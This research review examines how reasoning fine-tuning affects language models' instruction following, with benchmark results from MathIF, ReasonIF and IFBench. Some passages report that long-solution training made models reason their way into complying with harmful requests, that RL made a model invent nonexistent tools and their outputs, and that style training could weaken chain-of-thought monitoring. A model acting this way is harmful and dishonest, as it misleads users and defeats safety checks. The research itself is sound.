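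Whether extra data helps also depends on the model that generated it. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on maths solutions from two teacher models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion, and repetition helped with both. When they quadrupled the update budget, the best average score rose from 26.1 to 35.5 per cent with the larger teacher but fell from 21.6 to 20.8 per cent with the smaller one.

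Qwen3-4B scored highest at eight epochs and had lost more than half of that peak score by 128, which suggests that fixing the number of epochs in advance is risky. Because the budget was fixed, more epochs also meant fewer distinct examples, so the decline could come from too much repetition, too little variety, or both.

The advantage may also be specific to long reasoning. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers business tasks such as customer support and leasing. In its experiments, replacing repeated examples with new ones always lowered the validation loss when the number of example passes was held equal. Kopiczko and colleagues also saw validation loss get worse with repetition, but found that it was a poor guide to reasoning scores, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

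The effect on instruction following is more worrying. In the same study, Qwen3-8B scored 0.78 on IFEval before fine-tuning, 0.73 after two epochs on the support task and 0.34 after eight. Qwen3-14B gained almost 5 points over eight epochs of long maths solutions, but it was a base model and had less instruction-following ability to lose. When data is repeated on a model that already follows instructions, that ability needs a separate test. So does robustness, because a model can keep its benchmark scores while becoming more fragile, as Ruan and colleagues found after ten epochs on short solutions.

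### New reasoning or existing ability

Researchers disagree about whether SFT teaches a model to reason or brings out abilities it already had from pretraining. If it mostly brings out existing abilities, a small set of solutions that demonstrates the right habits should be enough, and further progress depends on better pretraining. If SFT teaches reasoning, more and harder solutions are worth collecting.

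Some of the best evidence that fine-tuning can bring out existing ability comes from training data that could not have taught the skill being tested. Countdown contains no competition maths, but training on it nearly tripled Qwen3-14B's AIME score. Yu and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning. Those examples can't teach much maths, but they can show a model that it should write at length and check its work. Kopiczko and colleagues also lean towards the view that training brings out existing ability, because their models improved even as they became worse at predicting new solutions.

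On the other side, Yu and colleagues point to studies that use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers to a problem is correct. Suppose training raises a base model's success rate on a problem from 1 in 100 attempts to 40 in 100. Pass@1,000 hardly changes, because it was already almost 100 per cent. But if training raises pass@k even when *k* is large, the model is solving problems that were practically out of its reach before. Several studies report such increases after SFT.

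Pass@k has weaknesses as a test of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one about 63 per cent of the time. A base model that stops after 1,000 tokens may also run out of room on a long problem, even if it can do every step correctly. A higher pass@k after training could then come from longer answers.

Yu and colleagues also cite evidence that models trained on chains of thought can combine simple skills to solve more complex problems they have not seen. Chess is a different kind of test because the starting model was very poor at it. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, a model with 7 billion parameters played chess better than leading open reasoning models after SFT on chess data and then RL. It seems unlikely that pretraining supplied all of that skill, but the result does not show how much came from SFT and how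 much from RL.

Both effects probably occur, in proportions that depend on the model and the test. The four-dataset comparison allows a rough estimate for Qwen3-14B. Training on Countdown produced about four-fifths as much gain on MATH-500 as training on long maths solutions, but only about half as much on the AIME. Since the game taught no competition maths, these gains must have relied on maths the model already knew. The extra gain from long maths solutions could come from new technique, but those solutions might also be better than Countdown at bringing out existing knowledge, and the model trained on them wrote nearly twice as much on each AIME problem.

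## How reasoning training affects instruction following

A reasoning model may follow instructions poorly because its training weakened that ability, or because it started as a base model with little of that ability and was never trained in it. The two cases look the same in the final score, and much of the evidence mixes them together.

### Constraints on maths answers

A model trained only on maths might do badly on IFEval because the prompts are unlike its recent training data. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) ruled out that explanation by attaching constraints to maths problems. Their benchmark, MathIF, has 420 prompts, with problems ranging from GSM8K to the AIME. The prompts are split equally between those with one, two and three constraints, drawn from a list of 15 that a program can check. The constraints cover the answer's length, wording, language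 and format, and how it begins or ends.

MathIF has two scores for instruction following, which work like IFEval's prompt-level and instruction-level scores. For a prompt with *n* constraints, where the indicator 𝟙 is 1 if the response meets constraint *C_i* and 0 if it does not, they are

$$\text{HAcc} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[C_i], \qquad \text{SAcc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[C_i]$$

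A response that meets two of its three constraints has a hard accuracy (HAcc) of 0 and a soft accuracy (SAcc) of 0.67, whether or not it solves the maths problem.

In May 2025, Fu and colleagues tested how well 23 open reasoning models followed constraints on their answers to maths problems. Hard accuracy, the share of answers that met every constraint, ranged from 7.62 to 50.71 per cent. The table shows six of the models, with their maths accuracy on the same problems with and without the constraints.

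| Model | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Maths, no constraints | Maths, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50.7 | 67.1 | 71.4 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1 | 61.4 | 68.1 | 58.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 41.4 | 61.1 | 71.2 | 54.1 |
| s1-32B | 21.0 | 41.8 | 62.9 | 61.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 15.5 | 35.5 | 65.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 7.6 | 21.4 | 44.1 | 44.3 |

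Model size was a poor predictor of how well models followed instructions, since a 4-billion-parameter model did better than one with 70 billion. Problem difficulty mattered a great deal. Qwen3-14B met every constraint on 71 per cent of the GSM8K prompts but on only 20 per cent of the harder AIME prompts.

In Fu and colleagues' results for the 23 models, maths accuracy without constraints and hard accuracy have a correlation of about +0.77, probably because well-trained models tend to be good at both. Fu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that models which reason better often follow instructions worse. If there is such a trade-off, it has to appear within a single model.

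The paper offers two pieces of evidence that reasoning and instruction following conflict. The first is that few responses were both correct and compliant, but one would expect that from a weak model even if the two abilities were unrelated. Qwen3-0.6B got 32 per cent of the constrained problems right and met all the constraints on 28 per cent. If the abilities were unrelated, 9 per cent of its responses would be both correct and compliant, 23 per cent only correct and 19 per cent only compliant. The second, stronger piece of evidence is that adding constraints lowered maths accuracy in 21 of the 23 models. Some of that drop may come from scoring, since a constraint such as answering in another language could make a right answer harder for a program to recognise.

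### Reasoning training on four base models

To measure the effect of training directly, Fu and colleagues started from four base models: Qwen2.5 and the maths-focused Qwen2.5-Math, each in 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions. An open reasoning model, QwQ-32B, wrote long solutions to about 40,000 maths problems. The researchers discarded solutions with wrong answers or chains of thought over 8,192 tokens, which left 18,000.

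They trained each base model in three ways: SFT on these solutions, SFT followed by RL, and RL alone. The RL rewarded correct final answers, and a variant of RL alone added a small bonus for using the markers that separate reasoning from the answer. In each cell below, the first number is hard accuracy on MathIF and the second is average accuracy on five maths tests.

| Base model | Before training | SFT | SFT, then RL | RL alone | RL with format bonus |
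|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00 / 1.21 | 7.86 / 4.20 | 7.86 / 12.54 | 9.52 / 14.58 | 10.95 / 11.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95 / 13.59 | 7.86 / 23.10 | 7.62 / 32.82 | 10.48 / 28.39 | 14.52 / 24.80 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28 / 18.91 | 7.86 / 14.39 | 7.14 / 24.71 | 8.33 / 24.88 | 7.62 / 23.95 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76 / 20.68 | 8.09 / 29.11 | 8.57 / 40.65 | 7.85 / 32.61 | 7.86 / 32.66 |

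The clearest result is for Qwen2.5-7B. SFT raised its maths score from 13.59 to 23.10 but lowered its hard accuracy, the share of prompts on which it met every constraint, from 15.95% (67 of 420) to 7.86% (33 of 420). That fall is too large to put down to chance.

The other three models passed six to nine fewer prompts after SFT. When a model passes only about 40 prompts, chance typically moves the count by about six, so no single drop is strong evidence of a decline. The pattern across models is more convincing, since 15 of the 16 trained models scored below their starting point.

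All four models passed 33 or 34 prompts after SFT, although they had started from different scores. This looks like a floor, since a model that ignores the constraints will still meet some of them by accident, such as a minimum word count it would have reached anyway. If the floor is near 8 per cent, three of these base models could barely follow instructions before SFT. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much the same training would damage a model that follows instructions well.

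These scores were also measured only at the end of training. When Ren and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model for longer, its IFEval score fell by 12 points and then recovered almost completely. Fu and colleagues may have stopped training before a similar recovery. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B shows some sign of this, because it got worse at maths after SFT, as small models often do when they have learned to copy the length of the solutions but not yet the method. Fu and colleagues also stopped generation at 16,384 tokens, so a model that produced overly long reasoning may have reached the limit before it wrote the reply.

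The RL results in the table show that SFT reduced Qwen2.5-7B's instruction following more than its gain in maths required. After RL with the format bonus, the model scored 24.80 at maths, compared with 23.10 after SFT, and passed 61 prompts instead of 33. The bonus did not help the two maths-focused models, but they had little instruction-following ability to preserve.

### Losing an ability or never gaining it

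Instruct models start out much better at following instructions than base models, and some have become worse at it after reasoning training. Fu and colleagues compared three reasoning models with the instruct models they were trained from, using prompt-level IFEval scores with strict checking.

| Instruct model | IFEval | Reasoning model built from it | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 90.4 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 78.7 |
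| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 81.0 | s1-32B | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 80.0 | OlympicCoder-32B | 57.1 |

These drops of 12 to 23 points are far too large to be noise and reflect a real loss of ability. Scores also fell by 9 to 13 points on FollowBench, where another language model judges compliance. s1-32B's developers trained it on only about 1,000 solutions, so a small dataset can evidently do a lot of harm to instruction following, even if it contains nothing that contradicts an instruction.

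Reasoning training does not always cause a large loss of instruction following in an instruct model. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason before calling software tools. Its IFEval score fell only from 62.4 to 59.8, and its score on ComplexBench, which combines several constraints in a request, fell from 60.8 to 59.4. The training method or the data could explain why the loss was smaller than after SFT on long maths solutions.

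Fine-tuning a base model only on worked solutions does not specifically train it to obey instructions such as word limits. *Olmo 3* (2025) tested the effect of this by fine-tuning a version of the earlier OLMo 2 model on 100,000 long solutions, which gave an IFEval score of 35.7. With up to 100,000 additional examples of requests with constraints, also with reasoning, the score rose to 70.4. The MATH score barely changed, from 74.6 to 74.5, but one programming score fell from 35.4 to 25.0. Much of the poor instruction following after the first run was therefore due to the lack of such examples in the training data.

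The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model shows the same pattern at full scale. About 16 per cent of its 2.27 million supervised fine-tuning examples are for precise instruction following. Many of its maths problems come from the OpenThoughts collection, which also supplied the training data for OpenThinker3-7B.

| Model | Started from | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, after SFT | Base model | 94.4 | 77.9 |
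| OpenThinker3-7B | Instruct model | 94.5 | 51.7 |

The two models do equally well on this maths test, but the one trained from a base model follows instructions far better than the one trained from an instruct model. Their underlying networks also differ, so the starting point may not explain the whole gap. Still, the comparison suggests that starting from a model that already follows instructions helps little if it is then trained on over a million reasoning examples without any practice in following instructions.

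### Instructions about the reasoning itself

So far the constraints have applied to the reply. A user might also want some control over the chain of thought, for example to keep it short to save money or to read it in their own language. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, October 2025) introduces a benchmark for such requests and reports results for six open models.

Each of the 300 prompts in ReasonIF pairs a maths, science or common-sense question with one instruction about the reasoning: use a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, write in JSON, use only capitals, or avoid commas. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 has to add 10 and 5 while reasoning in fewer than five words. It breaks the limit by discussing it at the start of its reasoning, then gives the right answer.

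For comparison, Kwon and colleagues asked the same models to follow the same instructions while explaining their reasoning in the visible reply. On average, the models complied in 57.3 per cent of replies but only 15.6 per cent of chains of thought. The best model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, complied in 78.7 per cent of replies and 25.0 per cent of chains of thought.

The 15.6 per cent figure probably overstates how well the models follow instructions. Of the 52 prompts that specify a language, 14 specify English, so a model that always reasons in English would get 27 per cent of them right. Kwon and colleagues also set each word limit so that a model would stay under it about 20 per cent of the time without being asked. A model that ignored every instruction would therefore still score about 8 per cent overall. DeepSeek-R1 did follow the language instructions every time, but all six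 models scored zero on JSON and on capitals.

Scores were lower on harder questions, as they had been on MathIF. Pointing out the failure and asking for another attempt helped, but no model got above 45 per cent. The comparison is biased towards the second attempt because the researchers repeated only the prompts that a model had failed, so its score could not go down.

Models seem to break instructions about their reasoning mainly because they never learned to follow them. RL for reasoning usually rewards the final answer, and developers have paid little attention to whether the reasoning before it follows the user's instructions. In a brief trial, Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned one model on reasoning that did follow instructions, which raised its compliance from 11 to 27 per cent.

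Making a model larger does not seem to be enough to make it follow instructions. In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) checked four Qwen3 models against IFEval's constraints, assessing their reasoning and their replies separately.

| Parameters | Constraints met in the reply | Constraints met in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 70.3 | 33.9 |
| 4 billion | 84.7 | 35.9 |
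| 8 billion | 87.0 | 39.3 |
| 14 billion | 89.9 | 38.2 |

The larger models followed instructions much better in their replies but hardly any better in their reasoning. However, IFEval's constraints were written for replies, so "use no commas" could reasonably apply only to the text that the user will read. ReasonIF is the fairer test because its instructions explicitly apply to the reasoning.

Puerto and colleagues care about instruction following in reasoning because it affects privacy. A model may copy a password or home address into its reasoning despite being told not to, and an attacker may be able to extract the hidden reasoning. They also note that some researchers read chains of thought to detect misbehaviour, and that training that shapes the style of this text could make it less reliable for that purpose. So it is not obvious that developers should aim for perfect scores on ReasonIF.

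### Has the gap narrowed?

It has narrowed a lot for replies. The best evidence comes from IFBench. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced this benchmark because many models had become good at IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint without becoming good at others. IFBench has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. In mid-2025, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50 per cent.

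Models that are good at reasoning can also do well on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, an independent ranking. In late November 2026, Grok 4.3 had the top score, 83.3 per cent, followed by Grok 4.20 in its reasoning mode and MiniMax-M3, both with 82.9.

Models with similar reasoning scores can still differ widely in instruction following, which is also evidence against a fixed trade-off between the two. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) compares NVIDIA's small reasoning model with two others.

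| Model | AIME 2025 | GPQA | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 89.1 | 73.0 | 71.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 91.7 | 71.5 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 85.0 | 73.4 | 51.0 |

The larger model described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) scored 79.2 on GPQA and 72.6 on IFBench. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives scores for the largest model in the family after each stage of training. HLE in the table is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects.

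| Stage | IFBench | LiveCodeBench | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 62.3 | 85.5 | 19.7 |
| After RL | 78.4 | 87.4 | 25.6 |
| After on-policy distillation | 81.7 | 89.0 | 26.7 |

Reasoning and instruction following improved together. The distillation stage used several specialist teachers, including one that NVIDIA had trained with RL on instruction-following tasks such as strict formats and instructions that change during a conversation. Because the run trained instruction following directly, the gains in it are not evidence that reasoning training alone would have produced them.

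Small open models score lower on IFBench. The finished Olmo 3 Think 7B scored 88.2 on IFEval but only 41.6 on IFBench, so much of what it had learned seems to apply only to familiar constraints. IFBench's own constraints could now become familiar too, because they have been public since 2025 and developers can write training tasks that closely resemble them. An IFBench score of 83 is good evidence that a model can follow rules that a program can check, but weaker evidence that it can follow a request such as "keep the tone friendly but don't joke".

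There is no similar sign that models have improved at following instructions about their reasoning. No ranking of late-2026 models on ReasonIF appears to exist. Kwon and colleagues left out the Claude models and OpenAI's o-series because their developers did not release the full reasoning text needed for scoring.

### Refusing harmful requests

Models also learn rules that apply without a user stating them, such as refusing to help with serious harm. Ren and colleagues found that SFT on long maths solutions weakens this rule as well. They gave three base models a standard set of harmful requests before and after SFT, and had GPT-4.1 judge the responses. They counted only responses with the judge's worst rating as failures.

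All three models complied with harmful requests substantially more often after training on long solutions. The increase was much smaller after training on the matching "summaries" set, which leaves out the exploration. Both sets contain only maths, so the models did not learn to comply from examples of compliance.

Before training, the models often refused harmful requests in a sentence or two. After training on long solutions, they typically began their reasoning with a warning, found a justification, such as an educational purpose, and then gave the harmful content with caveats. Ren and colleagues searched the responses for this kind of self-justification.

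| Training | Responses with self-justifying reasoning |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 6.3% |
| Solutions without exploration | 31.0% |
| Long solutions | 67.3% |

They suggest that long solutions teach a model to keep looking for a way past any obstacle, including a rule against answering. The matched datasets make it likely that the exploration causes much of the change, but it is less clear that it does so through self-justification. The share of self-justifying responses had a correlation of 0.98 with the rate of harmful compliance across checkpoints, but there were only a handful of checkpoints and each had changed in many other ways. A model that writes more before it answers is also more likely to use phrases that the search would catch. The rise from 6.3 to 31.0 per cent shows that maths SFT had some effect even without the exploration.

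Yin and colleagues found something similar when they tested whether a model admits that it cannot do a task. They asked for information that requires a tool, such as the current time in a particular place, but gave the model no tools. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made up a tool or its output in 34.8 per cent of cases. After the RL that barely changed its IFEval score, the rate was 90.2 per cent, so IFEval alone would not have revealed this side effect.

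When they repeated the training without the reasoning step, the rate rose only to 41.4 per cent. They take this as evidence that reasoning itself caused the larger increase. That may be right, but the version with reasoning also learned the training task much better, with a reward of 0.45 against 0.28, so it had probably changed more in every respect. They also found that RL on GSM8K, which involves no tools, made the model invent tools more often, and this result is harder to explain away.

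Like instruction following, refusal seems to depend on the training mix. *Olmo 3* reports a combined safety score, where higher is better, of 31.6 for OpenThinker3-7B. The Olmo model scored 65.8 after SFT and 70.7 by the end of its training. About 90,000 of Olmo's SFT examples, only 4 per cent, were about safety. The two models started from different networks, so the safety examples may not account for the whole difference.

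## Why long reasoning can lead a model to miss instructions

Reasoning training lengthens a model's chain of thought, and this alone could make the model worse at following instructions. Fu and colleagues propose that the extra text separates the user's instruction from the answer, so the model gives less attention to the instruction and breaks it more often.

The first two steps almost certainly happen. Fine-tuning on long solutions made Qwen3-14B's MATH-500 answers almost five times as long, and an instruction such as "use no commas" stays in the prompt while the model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning after it. The evidence for the other two steps is more mixed.

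### Attention to the instruction

A language model uses attention to draw on earlier text. For every new token, the model gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. If all the weights were equal, the share given to a 10-token instruction in a 100-token prompt would fall from 10 per cent at the start of the response to 0.16 per cent after 6,000 tokens of reasoning.

Real weights are far from equal, so *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measures how quickly a prompt's influence fades. Xiang gave small models two different prompts followed by the same text, then compared the models' internal states along that text. In trained models, the difference shrank roughly as t^−0.55 to t^−0.7, where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. When t is ten times as large, the difference is about 20 to 28 per cent of its earlier size.

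The text in these tests was unrelated to the prompt, whereas a chain of thought can repeat the instruction. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) reports that models answering GSM8K problems keep returning to a few key points in their reasoning, including the conditions of the problem. *Echoes as Anchors* (2026) links correct answers to restating the question in the reasoning. A model could therefore give little attention to the original instruction and still follow a copy of it in the chain of thought.

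Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, measured attention to instructions directly. They had GPT-4o mark the words in each prompt that state a constraint, then calculated the average weight that the answer's tokens gave to those words. They did this once for a direct answer and once for an answer written after some reasoning:

$$\Delta\beta = \bar\beta_{\text{direct}} - \bar\beta_{\text{reasoning}}$$

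Attention to the constraints fell in most cases, and the drop was larger on average where reasoning had made compliance worse. These attention results come from models with only 1 and 1.5 billion parameters.

Attention to the instructions is almost guaranteed to fall somewhat during reasoning, because the added tokens share the same total weight. The larger fall in failed cases is better evidence that lost attention contributes to missed instructions, but it is still only a correlation. Xiang also warns that attention weights don't reliably show influence, since some tokens receive a lot of weight but pass on little information. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) describes this in deeper layers, which put up to 32.9 per cent of their attention on the opening system prompt.

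Changing the attention gives a stronger test. When Xiang increased the attention weight on the instruction, models followed it more often, but they also repeated it. In longer conversations, a constant increase worked as well as one that grew with the length of the text. These results support a link between attention and compliance, but they don't show that distance from the instruction is the main problem.

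### Length and compliance on MathIF

Fu and colleagues took three models' responses to MathIF, their set of maths problems with added constraints, and sorted them into six groups by the length of the reasoning. The models met fewer constraints in the groups with longer reasoning.

However, harder problems usually lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain this pattern. Qwen3-32B, one of the three models, met every constraint on 73 per cent of the GSM8K prompts but only 18 per cent of the AIME prompts. If its shortest reasoning chains came mainly from GSM8K and its longest from the AIME, compliance would fall as length increased even if length had no effect. The longest group may also include responses that ran out of tokens before the reply.

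Other studies suggest that task difficulty matters apart from reasoning length. *CIFE* (2025), which tests constraints on code, reports lower compliance on harder tasks for all 14 of its models, including ones without explicit reasoning. Kwon and colleagues found that models followed instructions about their reasoning less often on the question sets where they were less accurate, with an average correlation of 0.78. The correlation stayed positive for all six models after the researchers controlled for reasoning length. But they tested each model on only five question sets, which is very little data for separating the effects of difficulty and length.

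A better comparison would use short and long responses to the same prompt. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) does this for accuracy, comparing each response's length with the average length of correct responses to the same question. Accuracy on partly solvable questions was highest at or slightly below that average. Nobody appears to have published the same analysis for compliance with instructions.

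Fu and colleagues tested the effect of longer reasoning on GSM8K problems. Whenever DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was about to end its reasoning, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. As they increased the number of forced continuations from two to eight, the share of constraints the model met fell steadily. The problems stayed the same, so their difficulty cannot explain the decline. But the experiment used one small model and 90 prompts, and text written after the model would have stopped may do harm for reasons other than its length.

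They also continued training the same model with RL on maths, using different limits on response length. Responses over the limit earned no reward, so a low limit encouraged short reasoning. In the table, hard accuracy again counts only responses that met every constraint, while soft accuracy gives partial credit.

| Length limit in RL | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Average on five maths tests |
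|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 17.14 | 36.62 | 36.13 |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.05 | 39.88 | 28.73 |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.43 | 36.75 | 36.32 |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.91 | 35.87 | 40.03 |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.29 | 34.13 | 39.82 |

Soft accuracy fell with every increase in the token limit, as the hypothesis predicts. Hard accuracy fell from 19.05 to 14.29 per cent, a difference of 20 prompts out of 420. Chance alone would produce a difference that large roughly one time in 15. Maths scores had stopped improving by 4,000 tokens, so the last increase in the limit lowered compliance without any benefit.

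### Repeating the constraint

If a model misses instructions because they are too far from the answer, repeating them closer to it should help. Fu and colleagues added "Wait" and a copy of the constraints at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy rose from 43.81 to 59.29 per cent, but the share of maths problems it solved fell from 70.00 to 63.81 per cent.

They see this as evidence of a trade-off, but their other two models lost much more maths accuracy for each point they gained in instruction following. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gained 4.5 points in hard accuracy and lost 9.3 in maths. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B gained less than one point in soft accuracy and lost 22 in maths. Such small gains can't explain losses that large. The interruption itself may have disrupted the answer, which the researchers could have checked by inserting an unrelated sentence at the same point.

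A copy at the end is also a second reminder, so its position may not explain the gain in compliance. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes a similar method, which inserts a sentence such as "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas" into the reasoning. Inserting these sentences at the start of the reasoning raised IFEval scores by 3.0 to 6.7 points in four models. The researchers also tried inserting text at the end of the reasoning and at words such as "wait", but the start worked best, which suggests that distance from the answer is not the only factor. An early reminder may help because it can influence everything the model writes afterwards.

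### Asking ordinary models to reason first

Li and colleagues asked 15 models, most of them ordinary instruct models, to think through the constraints before answering. Compliance fell on IFEval in 13 of the 14 models they compared, and on ComplexBench in every model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had one of the largest drops on IFEval, from 75.2 to 59.0 per cent.

Researchers read more than 1,500 prompts to find out why reasoning can lead a model to miss instructions. Reasoning often helped models follow instructions about exact formats and unusual wording. One prompt asked for a cover letter that ended with a given phrase and nothing after it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a full stop when it answered directly, but left it out after reasoning that nothing could follow the phrase. Reasoning did harm when a model focused on the content and broke a simple rule, such as a word limit, or added something helpful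 that the user had ruled out, such as an English translation.

Some of the measured harm may come from the scoring. In one example, the user asked for an Italian haiku without commas. The haiku had none, but Li and colleagues counted a violation because the reasoning before it contained commas. They do not report how many such cases there were.

The drop was also much smaller in models trained to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6 on IFEval without its thinking mode and 90.2 with it, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.2 and DeepSeek-R1 83.3. Much of the drop may therefore come from asking a model to reason in a way it was not trained to.

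The length of a model's reasoning explained very little of the change in compliance relative to a direct answer to the same prompt. Correlations between the two, calculated separately for each model, were between −0.18 and +0.15. On IFEval, the two most negative correlations (−0.18 and −0.16) belonged to the two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. This fits the hypothesis that longer reasoning leads a model to miss instructions, but length accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation even in those models.

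Li and colleagues tried four remedies: putting corrected examples in the prompt, asking the model to check and revise its answer, letting the model decide whether to reason, and training a separate classifier to make that decision. The table shows IFEval scores for four of the models.

| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning | Examples | Self-check | Model decides | Classifier decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
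| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 84.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 85.6 | 77.3 | 44.5 | 84.3 | 77.3 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 59.0 | 36.8 | 65.1 | 59.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.6 | 57.7 | 63.4 | 74.3 | 59.7 | 68.8 |

They recommend the classifier as the most consistent method because it recovered much of the drop in scores that reasoning had caused. But in 10 of the 13 models with full IFEval results, using it still led to lower scores than answering directly. Self-checking beat direct answers in seven of the 13, but it needs a second response and lowered most models' scores on ComplexBench.

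### Newer models that comply better when they reason

In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning had the opposite effect. In the part of their benchmark that programs can check, each conversation has 4 to 10 user messages. Users state one to three format constraints along the way, and the final reply has to meet all of them. The researchers ran the same models with different amounts of reasoning.

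| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B (thinking off, on) | 16.0 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B (thinking off, on) | 22.3 | 37.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (low effort, high effort) | 12.7 | 23.1 |

With thinking on, the Qwen models wrote 5,300 to 6,100 tokens per response instead of about 700. The reasoning put thousands more tokens between the instructions and the reply, yet compliance rose by more than half. The models also met constraints from the first message as often as those from the last. Results may differ in much longer conversations, since Xu and colleagues cite a study in which accuracy fell over 50 turns.

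This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that any extra text before the answer does harm. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model plan around the constraints and check them. On MathIF, most of the reasoning has to be about a maths problem instead. Long reasoning may therefore do harm mainly when it is about something other than the instruction, though no one seems to have tested this by counting how often the reasoning mentions the constraints.

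Training probably matters too. In *The Instruction Gap* (2026), GPT-5 at medium effort broke 660 instructions, o4-mini 812 and DeepSeek-R1 1,061. All three are reasoning models, so reasoning alone can't explain the difference.

### What would show a trade-off

Fu and colleagues base one argument on four models, including Qwen3-0.6B, that gave fewer responses that were both correct and compliant than responses that were only correct or only compliant. Weak models can be expected to show this pattern even if reasoning and instruction following are unrelated.

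DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, another of the four models, solved 31.67 per cent of the constrained problems and met every constraint on 17.14 per cent. If correctness and compliance were independent, 0.3167 × 0.1714, or 5.4 per cent, of its responses would be both correct and compliant. For any model with a share *p* of correct responses and a share *q* of compliant ones, independence would mean that *pq* are both, *p*(1 − *q*) are only correct, and *q*(1 − *p*) are only compliant. The share that is both is smaller than the share that is only correct whenever *q* is below one half, and smaller than the share that is only compliant whenever *p* is below one half. All four models complied less than half the time, and only one solved more than half the problems, at 51.9 per cent.

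If the share of responses that are both correct and compliant were clearly below *pq*, such as 2 per cent instead of 5.4, that would be evidence of conflict. But this comparison can mislead if it mixes easy and hard problems. Suppose a model is correct on 80 per cent of easy problems and compliant on 60 per cent, but correct on only 20 per cent of hard problems and compliant on 10 per cent. If the two abilities are independent at each level and the test has equal numbers of easy and hard problems, 25 per cent of responses will be both correct and compliant. The overall averages of 50 and 35 per cent would predict only 17.5 per cent, and this difference could hide a real conflict.

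Researchers can avoid the problem by sampling many responses to a single prompt. If 60 out of 100 are correct and 30 are compliant, about 18 should be both if correctness and compliance are independent. A count of 8 would show that, on this prompt, the model's correct responses tend to comply less often than its incorrect ones.

### When a constraint makes the answer wrong

Another way to test for conflict is to add constraints to a problem that the model can already solve. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had answered correctly and derived five constraints from each answer, covering length, keywords, style, method and structure. If the answer had 20 sentences, for example, a constraint might require at least 18. The model's original answer already met these constraints, so adding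 them should not have made the problem harder. They then measured how often the model still got the right answer, which they call SustainScore.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 96.7 per cent of its correct answers in maths, 92.6 per cent in programming and 85.0 per cent on questions that combine several facts. Most other models lost more. In one problem that Claude got wrong, three people had 40, 36 and 46 crabs. Claude worked out all three numbers correctly while following instructions about length, style, method and a forbidden word, but gave the total as 86 instead of 122.

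Some of the loss comes from rewording the problem, which can itself change a model's answer. When Qi and colleagues lengthened maths problems to match the constrained versions without adding any requirements, six models kept 92.6 to 97.9 per cent of their correct answers. With constraints, they kept 86.5 to 91.3 per cent, so the constraints themselves account for a drop of about 3 to 8 points in maths. Telling the models to put the correct solution first did not remove the loss.

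The programming tasks had no such control, and some failures on them have little to do with reasoning. In one case, a function or variable name had to include the word "close". Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote correct code but added the word to the name of the function it had been told to write, so the tests could not find the function.

Qi and colleagues found that models gave more attention to the constraints in failed answers than in successful ones. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, but they counted broken constraints as failures, whereas Qi and colleagues counted wrong answers. A model might break constraints when it gives them too little attention and get the problem wrong when it gives them too much. The studies also calculate attention differently, and neither shows that attention caused the failures.

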